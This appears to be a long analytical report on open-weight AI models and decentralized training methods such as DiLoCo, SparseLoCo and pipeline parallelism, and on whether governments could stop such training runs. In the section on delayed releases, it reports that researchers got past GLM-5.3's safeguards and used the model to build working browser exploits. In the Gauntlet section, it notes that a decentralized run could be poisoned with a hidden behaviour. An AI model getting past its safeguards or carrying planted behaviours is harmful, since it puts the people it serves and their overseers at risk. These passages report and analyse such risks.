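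All of these estimates start from the date a closed model was released, but leading companies often have stronger models that they have not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Open models are therefore further behind the leading companies' best models than behind their released ones.

### The lag after November 2026

The lag between open and closed models shrinks when a strong open model comes out and grows when a strong closed one does. On September 1, 2026, a few weeks after the release of GLM-5.3, Mozilla put the lag at five ECI points. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Epoch AI scored it at 174 in its November 11 newsletter, five points above the previous record, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the following week.

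The published averages predate these models, so this estimate of the lag is rough. The best closed model on September 1 scored no more than 169, the record until November, so the best open model scored no more than 164. That is at least ten points below Fable 5.2, or more than eight months at the recent rate of progress. Open models have improved since September with Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag in early December is probably shorter than it would otherwise be, but still longer than the roughly four months of early September. Epoch also revises old scores as new results come in, which can shift such comparisons by a few points.

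### Who makes the leading open models

Moonshot AI and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, make the strongest Chinese open models. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents Kimi K3.1 Pro as the company's most capable open-weight model, in the same size class as Kimi K3. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is much smaller, with 753 billion parameters, according to *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026).

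American companies were far behind Chinese ones in open-weight models until October 2026. That month, Meta released Muse Spark Open and the startup Reflection released its first model, Beam. Without these two releases, by Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have outperformed the best Western one. Muse Spark Open roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models, though it remained behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The French company Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in the same week and published its weights later in October.

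Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1. The Rundown AI reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

| Model | Developer | Country | Weights published or model announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | August 2026 |
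| Muse Spark Open | Meta | United States | October 2026 |
| Beam | Reflection | United States | October 2026 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | October 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | November 2026 |
| Ergo | Amazon | United States | December 2026 |

### Why companies publish weights, and when they hold back

A company that publishes a model's weights can still make money from the model by selling access and through its licence terms. Meta requires a separate agreement from any business that deploys Muse Spark Open and earns more than $20 million a month. Lambert says developers use such clauses to negotiate a share of hosting companies' revenue. The clauses are untested in court, and Lambert expects many users to ignore them.

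Open weights also attract customers that closed models do not suit. AISI notes that an organisation can run an open model without sending data to the developer, and that no provider can later change or withdraw it. Open models can also be cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Low prices put pressure on closed competitors. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that good, cheap open models will turn AI models into a commodity and destroy the leading laboratories' profits. Such a change would matter less to Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, or to Amazon, which rents out computing power and can profit from whichever models its customers run.

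National considerations also favor open releases. Amazon pitches Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, which accounted for seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten. Publishing weights probably also helps China because its companies have limited access to advanced chips, and foreign hosts can serve open Chinese models to the rest of the world on their own hardware. Lambert finds that Western models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance.

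Companies do not always follow these incentives, and some publish enough to attract users while selling access to something better. Meta offered its Muse Spark model only through an API in April 2026, after years of publishing its Llama models. When it returned to open weights with Muse Spark Open, it kept its newest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, closed. Lambert thinks the open model is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although Muse Spark 1.3 was already out. According to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba, another large Chinese developer, has published many of its Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API.

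Safety has become another stated reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 by subscription and published the weights later. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, calls this the first case they know of in which a Chinese laboratory publicly cited safety to justify such a delay. The delay also helped Z.ai commercially, because nobody else could sell access to the model in the meantime.

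The delay probably did not make the released model much safer. Z.ai had added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these work only if whoever hosts the model keeps them on. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Ament, Edelman and Barry met no refusals when they used the model to attack Firefox (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). Starting from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed.

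Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing hacking data from its training before publishing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Restoring a skill that a model never learned is harder than removing a refusal. But Ament and colleagues point to early benchmark results suggesting that Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of attack.

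### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Downloading a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, they take up:

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer the model's 1,400 gigabytes of weights in a little over three hours, and an inexpensive drive could store them. To run at a useful speed, however, the model has to fit in the memory of AI chips. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need at least 18 chips. The software also needs memory for the text it is processing, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Servers typically hold eight chips, so a practical minimum would be three servers, or 24 chips in total. A mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic for each token but not the memory, because the next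 token may need any of the experts.

A well-funded company or university can afford this, but very few individuals can. Smaller models are more accessible. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up about 377 gigabytes, so it fits on a single eight-chip server. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trailed the frontier by a year or less.

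Running open models involves obstacles besides hardware. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, and nearly as many named security and compliance, maintenance, or the difficulty of deployment. Most people and businesses will find it easier to rent access from a host. Hosts are companies with addresses and datacenters, so governments can regulate them. However, a user refused by one host can try another in a different country or rent the chips directly.

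### Open weights and the four tests

Until publication, these models have the same results on the four tests as Llama 3.1 405B. Private companies make the decisions, provide the chips and pay for the work, and a government could stop them. Z.ai is a partial exception because its investors include Chinese state funds.

Once a model's weights are published, its users decide what to do with it and run it at their own expense on chips they own or rent. A government that wanted to stop a particular use would have to find the user or the host.

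The release of new models is still subject to national law. Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it, and China's draft export rules would exempt technology already public. If either government decided to restrict open releases, it would need to regulate only a few companies. People could keep running and fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro or Muse Spark Open indefinitely, but those models would fall further behind with each new closed release.

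## How a model can be trained over the internet

Decentralized training would make it harder for governments to control new models if it worked at a large enough scale, because the machines used in a training run would belong to many owners in many places. Several groups have trained models with billions of parameters this way. One of the largest runs, Covenant-72B, produced a model roughly as good as one Meta released in 2023.

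### Why ordinary training needs a datacenter

At each step of pre-training, the software computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing which way and how strongly to change that weight to make the correct tokens more likely. One machine would take far too long to process all the text, so developers give each of many machines a full copy of the model and a share of each batch. Each machine computes a gradient from its share, and then all the machines apply the average of those gradients, which keeps the copies identical. Engineers call this data parallelism.

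The exchange happens at every step, and a gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. With 72 billion parameters at 32 bits each, a machine has to send:

72 × 10⁹ × 32 bits = 2.3 × 10¹² bits

At 100 megabits per second, one transfer takes about 23,000 seconds, or 6.4 hours. Epoch AI puts typical home upload speeds lower, at around 60 megabits per second. Covenant-72B took very roughly 165,000 steps, so with one upload per step at 100 megabits per second, the uploads alone would have taken more than a century. Links inside a datacenter carry hundreds of gigabits per second and make the same transfer in seconds.

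Besides slow connections, training over the internet has to cope with machine failures and untrusted contributors. Because all the machines wait for one another at each step, a single failure can stop the whole run. Avraham and colleagues point out that the training of Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, even though Meta owned and maintained the hardware. Volunteers' computers drop out more often than that. A permissionless run also has to accept work from strangers, some of whom may submit useless or harmful updates.

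### Exchanging updates less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a partial solution, DiLoCo, in 2023. It lets each machine train alone for many steps before it contacts the others. One round has four stages:

1. All machines start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each machine trains its copy on its own data for H steps.
3. Each machine subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The result is called a pseudo-gradient, because the next stage uses it as if it were a gradient.
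4. The machines average their pseudo-gradients and use the average to update the starting weights. Everyone begins the next round from the result.

For M machines that finish the round with weights θ₁ to θ_M, the update is:

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

OuterOpt is a second optimizer, separate from the one each machine uses for its own steps. In its simplest form it subtracts Δ from θ, which amounts to averaging everyone's weights. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) write in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that the model is much better if the outer optimizer also has momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.

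With 500 local steps per round, machines communicate 500 times less often. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers found only a small drop in performance at that setting. Some drop is expected because each copy drifts towards its own data during the round, and averaging the drifted copies gives a different result from synchronizing after every step.

The startup Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first model of this size that collaborators trained across the globe. Up to 14 servers, each with eight H100 chips, took part at once, and Prime Intellect approved the participants. The servers trained for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then exchanged updates rounded to 8 bits per value, which took 8.3 minutes, so they spent about 82% of their time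 computing.

Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on Epoch's capabilities index, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an Alibaba model from the same period with less than a sixth of the parameters. That is a poor result for a model of INTELLECT-1's size, but it looks better given that the two models used similar amounts of training compute.

### Sending less each time

DiLoCo makes exchanges rarer but does not make them smaller. At 32 bits per value, a model with 72 billion parameters would still need 6.4 hours for each upload. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, combines DiLoCo's long rounds with heavy compression. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give its equations, which for machine r come to:

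Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(β × eᵣ + Δᵣ))

new eᵣ = β × eᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ

new θ = θ − α × (average of sᵣ over all machines)

The first line is the same pseudo-gradient as in DiLoCo. In the second, Top-k keeps the k largest values in each block of the pseudo-gradient and sets the rest to zero. Q then rounds the kept values to 2 bits, so each takes one of four levels. The machine sends only the result, sᵣ.

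The third line is called error feedback. The machine stores whatever it did not send in a buffer, eᵣ, and adds a fraction β of it to the next round's pseudo-gradient. In Covenant-72B, β was 0.95. Suppose one weight's pseudo-gradient is 0.3 in every round and the machine sends only values above 0.8. The total is 0.3 in the first round, 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.585 in the second and about 0.86 in the third, when the machine sends it. Small changes that continue in the same direction are sent after a delay, while changes that reverse from round to round largely cancel out.

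The last line updates the shared model, where α sets the step size. Every machine makes the same calculation from the same messages, so they all end the round with identical weights.

Covenant-72B used blocks of 4,096 values and sent 64 from each. The recipient needs to know where each value belongs, and 12 bits are enough to number 4,096 positions (2¹² = 4,096). Each value therefore costs 2 + 12 = 14 bits:

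(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) = 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

A more elaborate code could in theory cut the position from 12 bits to about 7.4, but Lidin and colleagues found that such codes took too much extra work. With 146-fold compression, the update shrinks from 2.3 trillion bits to about 15.8 billion. Uploading it at 100 megabits per second takes a little over two and a half minutes once every 30 steps, which averages about five seconds per step, down from 6.4 hours.

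Downloading takes longer, because each machine needs the updates from all the others. With 20 machines, each one downloads 19 files of 15.8 billion bits each, which takes about 50 minutes at 100 megabits per second. SparseLoCo makes this kind of training practical on fast commercial connections, but a machine on an ordinary home connection would still spend most of its time waiting for updates.

### Covenant-72B and its anonymous contributors

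A company called Covenant AI organised the run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. The run began on September 12, 2025, after smaller permissionless runs of 1 to 8 billion parameters, according to Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*. The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all of them web text. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the figure for K2-Horizon and roughly a thousandth of what the largest closed models used.

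Participants needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips but no approval. At least 70 took part over the run. The system accepted up to 20 contributions per round and averaged 16.9. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. INTELLECT-1 reached 82% with a model one-seventh the size.

The published connection speeds are too slow for these times. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, but at that upload speed one upload would take 143 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole exchange. The numbers roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes, which are eight times larger. Participants would then have had connections of several gigabits per second, which is plausible for anyone renting a server with eight B200s.

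#### How Gauntlet scores contributions

The run used a scoring system called Gauntlet to screen contributions from strangers. Participants upload their compressed pseudo-gradients to online storage, and a program called a validator decides which ones to include. The validator first runs quick checks on every participant, such as whether they are online and have the current version of the model. It then tests updates from a sample of participants by measuring the model's loss (its prediction error) on a small amount of text before and after applying each update, since a useful update lowers the loss.

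A participant could try to avoid the work by copying someone else's update. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each participant particular data and compares how much their update improves the model on that data and on random data. Honest training should improve the model more on the assigned data, so a participant whose update does the opposite gets a negative score.

Because each measurement uses little data and involves luck, the validator also keeps a running ranking of participants, using a rating system designed for multiplayer games. It averages only the best-ranked updates, and it rescales them so no one can dominate the average by submitting very large numbers. Slightly more participants take part than the run needs, so a replacement is ready when someone leaves.

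Gauntlet is good at catching laziness and crude sabotage, because both show up in the loss. A subtler attacker might submit an update that improves predictions on ordinary text but also teaches the model a hidden behaviour. That would be hard to detect from the loss alone.

#### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with two other decentralized models and with models trained in datacenters. One of the two, Consilience, was trained on Nous Research's Psyche network. Its training used a different compression method, DeMo, and the operators approved participants in advance. All the scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

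| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Trained in | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Datacenter | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
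| Llama-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Datacenter | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

MMLU is a set of exam questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. Consilience scored no better than that, and INTELLECT-1 only slightly better. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, just above Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse than Llama-2-70B on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense.

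Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are "not fully controlled". The models differ in their data, training recipes and how they divide text into tokens. Developers have become much better at selecting web text since 2023, so better data could be hiding a real loss from the training method. A fair test would train the same model on the same data in a datacenter. The team did this only at a small scale, where SparseLoCo also did better than ordinary training on MMLU and ARC. The comparison does at least rule out serious damage from discarding more than 98% of the values in each update.

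The model is weak by current standards. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in his newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) that it would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

### Splitting the model between machines

Every participant in Covenant-72B had to hold the whole model, plus several optimizer values for each weight. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz writes that a server capable of this costs about $50 an hour to rent. Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos is developing a rival method, argues that such a run is permissionless only in theory, because almost nobody can afford to join.

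The alternative is pipeline parallelism, the approach used to train Pluralis-8B. It puts consecutive groups of layers, called stages, on different machines, so no machine needs enough memory for the whole model. A language model processes text one layer at a time, so the first machine can pass its results, called activations, to the second, and so on. The last machine compares the predictions with the real text. Corrections then pass through the machines in reverse order, and each machine works out how to change its own layers.

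Pluralis-8B had 32 layers in seven stages, with six layers in each of the first and last stages and four in each of the other five. Several machines held copies of each stage. Coordinating programs sent each piece of text through one machine per stage, giving more work to faster machines and skipping any that had failed.

This arrangement has its own communication problem. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, a stage in Pluralis-8B produces 5,120 numbers per token, or 671 megabits in total. Sending them over a 200-megabit-per-second connection would take more than three seconds, but the machines in the middle stages typically needed less than 0.3 seconds to process the passage, so they would have spent most of their time waiting.

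Pluralis cut the traffic between machines a hundredfold by changing the model. It restricted what each layer could add to the activations, so that everything a layer adds can be described with about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120. A machine sends only those 51, and the next one reconstructs the full set exactly. The drawback is a more constrained model, with 8.6 billion trainable parameters where an unrestricted version would have about 12 billion.

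The weights of machines holding the same stage also diverge during training. Every 20 steps, the machines averaged 5% of their weights while training continued, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. A new machine first spent 400 steps receiving these averages without contributing, then another 100 preparing its optimizer. This kept new machines with outdated weights from disrupting the run.

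#### What Pluralis-8B achieved

The model trained on 500 billion tokens between May 14 and June 23, 2026, using about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP. Contributors needed an approved type of graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The card requirement ruled out nearly all datacenter chips. Demand exceeded the system's capacity, so Pluralis admitted 208 of 612 would-be contributors, some with several machines, and allowed only about 60 machines at a time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the training speed stayed fairly steady at about 170,000 tokens per second.

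For each unit of computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a standard cluster of H100 chips training a Llama model of similar size. Over the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, its loss stayed only slightly higher than that of a reference model that Pluralis trained in a datacenter. The reference model had the same restricted layers and partial averaging, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the restrictions themselves reduced quality.

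Avraham and colleagues argue that the method should work better for larger models. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the size of the activations but roughly quadruples the computation in each layer, which leaves more time to send each result. Larger models may also need more stages, which would add delays and reduce the benefit.

Orion-100B tested the method on a model with 100 billion parameters. Macrocosmos rented 48 A100 chips in five American datacenters for only $1.25 an hour each. It divided the model into 16 stages and trained it at about 65% of the speed Cruz would expect if the chips were in one place. The company stopped the run after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so the run tested the system but didn't produce a useful model. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, Orion-100B would have needed almost four years to train on as much text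 as Covenant-72B did. Macrocosmos chose the chips itself and they were all identical, so it avoided most of the difficulties that Pluralis faced.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Reinforcement learning needs much less communication than pre-training. Most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, and a machine can do this alone once it has a copy of the model. It sends back text, which is tiny compared with a gradient.

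The machines need new weights as the model improves. For a model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each, downloading a new version at 100 megabits per second takes about 85 minutes. Asynchronous reinforcement learning makes this delay less of a problem by letting machines generate attempts with a slightly outdated model, often two to five updates behind, while the next version downloads.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines generated attempts at tasks, which were used to further train QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The system compared attempts at the same task and discarded any group in which all attempts scored the same, because there was no basis for favouring one over another. It therefore needed more attempts for each update, which shifted still more of the work to the scattered machines. According to Epoch AI, these used four times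 as much computing power as the machines that updated the weights. In December 2025, Epoch AI called INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run to date.

INTELLECT-2 also shows that decentralized training can build on open-weight releases. A network that cannot afford to pre-train a strong model can download one and improve it. This still depends on a company publishing its weights, and in this case the company had done the expensive part of the training in its own datacenters.

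For its next model, INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect ran a larger reinforcement learning project in a centralized setting. Epoch AI regards the project's success as a step towards larger decentralized runs. The choice of a centralized setting could equally suggest that a company with access to a cluster will prefer to use it, even if it has the software to train without one.

### How much efficiency is lost

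Time spent waiting for data is the easiest loss to measure, and in Covenant-72B it was only 5.5%. A less visible loss occurs because the many separate copies of the model drift apart during training, so the model learns less from the same amount of computation even if every chip is always busy.

From published experiments with DiLoCo, Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the penalty for n copies is:

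1.5^(log₈ n)

For 10,000 copies, log₈ n is about 4.4 and the penalty is about 6, so a decentralized project of that size would need about six times as much computation as a centralized one to reach the same quality. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and it goes far beyond anything people have tried. For the 20 copies in Covenant-72B, the formula gives a penalty of about 1.8, although SparseLoCo may do better than DiLoCo. Pipeline parallelism can limit the number of copies by splitting each one across many machines.

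More recent results from Google are more encouraging. Decoupled DiLoCo (Douillard and colleagues, April 2026) lets machines train without waiting for one another. It divides its chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A central program, the syncer, collects one piece of the model at a time from whichever learners are ready, averages the pieces and sends the result back while training continues. The syncer waits briefly for slower learners if there is time to spare, and it gives more weight to learners that have processed more data since their last update.

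The researchers simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each of which broke down once a year on average, so that a chip failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. Ordinary training spent 58%, even with software that let it continue on the remaining chips after a failure. The experiments used only thousands of real chips.

Decoupled DiLoCo also matched the quality of ordinary training in models of up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8% on a set of text benchmarks, against 70.1% for one trained the ordinary way. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's estimate that training with eight copies requires 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. Google's better averaging method may have reduced the penalty, or the benchmarks may be too coarse to show it. Small models trained on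 a trillion tokens improve slowly near the end of training, so even a substantial difference in compute might change their scores by less than a percentage point.

When Google mixed faster and slower chips, letting the syncer go ahead as soon as one learner was ready lowered average scores on image tasks from 37.6% to 25.7%. A short wait brought them back to 37.0% without leaving any chips idle. The system could also use spare capacity. In one test, adding three times as many chips during parts of a run shortened it by 38% without harming the model.

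Google's experiments were multi-site training at most, since one company controlled all the machines. The learners ran on professional hardware and needed no protection against strangers. The techniques would still help a decentralized network, where failures and mismatched chips are normal. They would help large companies at least as much, by letting them combine chips in different datacenters.

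### Attempts at larger runs

The runs so far have used vastly different amounts of compute, and a model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much it used. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about one seven-hundredth of the compute.

| Run | How machines share the work | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Full copies | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
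| Consilience | Full copies | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | Full copies | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B | Stages | 3.1 × 10²² | Anyone with a suitable graphics card, up to a limit |
| Orion-100B | Stages | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | Nobody outside the company |

Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that the developer Jon Durbin demonstrated training a model with 176 billion parameters, more than Orion-100B, across four machines on the internet. A demonstration like this can show that the software works, but producing a capable model would take months of training on many more machines.

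A project called Teutonic plans to train an even larger model. It has replaced Covenant AI, which left Bittensor, on the part of the network that hosted Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes Teutonic's goal of training a model with a trillion parameters. Teutonic's first major model, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 10 billion. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* presents the starting point for the next model, with 110 billion parameters, about 7.3 billion of them active. Its weights are random because pre-training has not begun.

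Teutonic also works very differently from Covenant-72B. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* explains that participants compete to improve a single model. Validators test each challenger on 10,000 samples of text, and the model with the lowest loss becomes the champion. Its owner collects all the rewards until another model beats it. Participants don't have to combine their machines, so the winner could train its entry alone in a datacenter. The contest decentralizes the decision about whose work to accept, but does not by itself let many small computers do the work of a large one.

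### Who could still stop a run

Pluralis-8B depended heavily on the company that organised it. Pluralis ran all 24 machines in the first and last stages, which supplied about 30% of the computing power. It also ran four machines in each middle stage. Only its machines calculated the averages that kept the copies in sync. The company decided who could join, assigned each newcomer to a stage, monitored the run and stored the checkpoints. Avraham and colleagues say that the run was "not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", although they hope to remove this dependence later.

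By the four tests, no government decided to train Pluralis-8B or supplied its chips. But any government with power over Pluralis could have ended the run by ordering the company to switch off its machines, even though the run had hundreds of contributors on several continents.

Covenant-72B would have been somewhat harder to stop. Each participant held a complete copy of the model and could have continued training from it. The participants exchanged updates through storage from Cloudflare, an American company that could have closed their accounts, but they could have moved to another provider. Their need for expensive chips was probably a greater weakness. About two dozen servers took part at any one time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and most participants had probably rented their servers from datacenters with known addresses.

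## Whether decentralized projects could gather enough compute

Methods like SparseLoCo let machines in different places train one model, but someone still has to supply the machines. Covenant-72B used about 200 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a time. The largest known training run took roughly a thousand times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and five American companies own most of the chips that could handle a run of that size.

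### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. According to its *AI Chip Owners explorer*, a Google TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of these by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone has about 5 million, a quarter of the world's supply, mostly in chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

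Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any of the largest American owners. This figure excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Adding the median to the official share would bring China to about 8%. Another estimate uses customs records to track where chips ended up rather than who owns them. It puts 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

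The remaining quarter of the world's chips, about 5 million H100-equivalents, belongs to smaller cloud companies, SpaceX and everyone else.

### Who uses them

Many AI developers rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and pay cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google for access. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies with very large numbers of chips, but the labs share these with advertising systems and, at Google, with cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each developer could use in December 2025, regardless of who owned it.

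| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

These medians add up to about 6.1 million chips, which was probably less than half of those in operation. The rest ran open-weight models or recommendation systems for videos and advertisements, or served smaller developers.

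A datacenter's owner may rent out all of its computing power. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a datacenter in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, but Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of it, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

A decentralized project can rent chips too, but it has to compete for them with companies that can sign contracts of that size. Renting also affects who could stop a training run. If most participants rent from the big American clouds, the US government could restrict their use of those machines by regulating five companies, no matter how many people around the world had joined.

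### How far behind decentralized runs are

Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The figures for the other models below come from earlier sections.

| Model | Where it trained | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Internet | 3.1 × 10²² | 0.06 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
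| K2-Horizon | Datacenter | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Datacenter | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 12 |
| GPT-5 | Datacenter | 6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 130 |
| Grok 4 | Datacenter | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 |

The leading companies no longer publish these numbers, so larger runs than Grok 4 may exist. If the frontier had kept growing fivefold a year since July 2025, the largest run would now be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the gap would be 10,000-fold. But a better model does not always require a larger run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have used 10²⁷ FLOP if it had continued the trend of earlier GPT models. That is about 16 times the estimate in the table.

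Epoch AI has also compared the speed of decentralized networks with that of datacenters. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the network that was training Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than the largest datacenters. The details of the run imply a much lower speed. Lidin and colleagues report that each participant processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, for 30 steps per round, and that 16.9 participants contributed to an average round:

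30 × 192 × 2,048 × 16.9 ≈ 200 million tokens per round

At this rate, 1.1 trillion tokens take about 5,500 rounds. Each round lasted 20 minutes plus 70 seconds of communication, so the whole run needed about 81 days, or 7.0 million seconds:

4.8 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 7.0 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

The two figures differ by a factor of 13. Counting participants whose work the system rejected would raise the average by less than half, and any interruptions to the run would lower it.

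Epoch AI's figure for the network may be closer to the chips' peak speed than to the speed they achieved. A B200 can perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second at peak. An average of 24.4 participants were active at a time, each with at least eight chips, for a combined peak of at least 8.8 × 10¹⁷. Training runs well below peak speed, and Epoch AI's figure for datacenters allows for this by assuming 30% of peak. Based on the network's average speed during the run, the largest datacenters were more than 4,000 times faster.

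### How long catching up would take

If decentralized runs grow faster than frontier runs, the gap between them shrinks by the same factor every year. For a starting gap G, decentralized growth of d times a year and frontier growth of f times a year, they meet after t years, when (d/f)ᵗ = G:

t = ln(G) ÷ ln(d/f)

From 2020 to 2025, decentralized runs grew about 600,000-fold, which Epoch AI converts to about 20 times a year, while frontier training compute grew about 5 times a year. With a gap of 1,000:

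ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20/5) = 6.91 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 5.0 years

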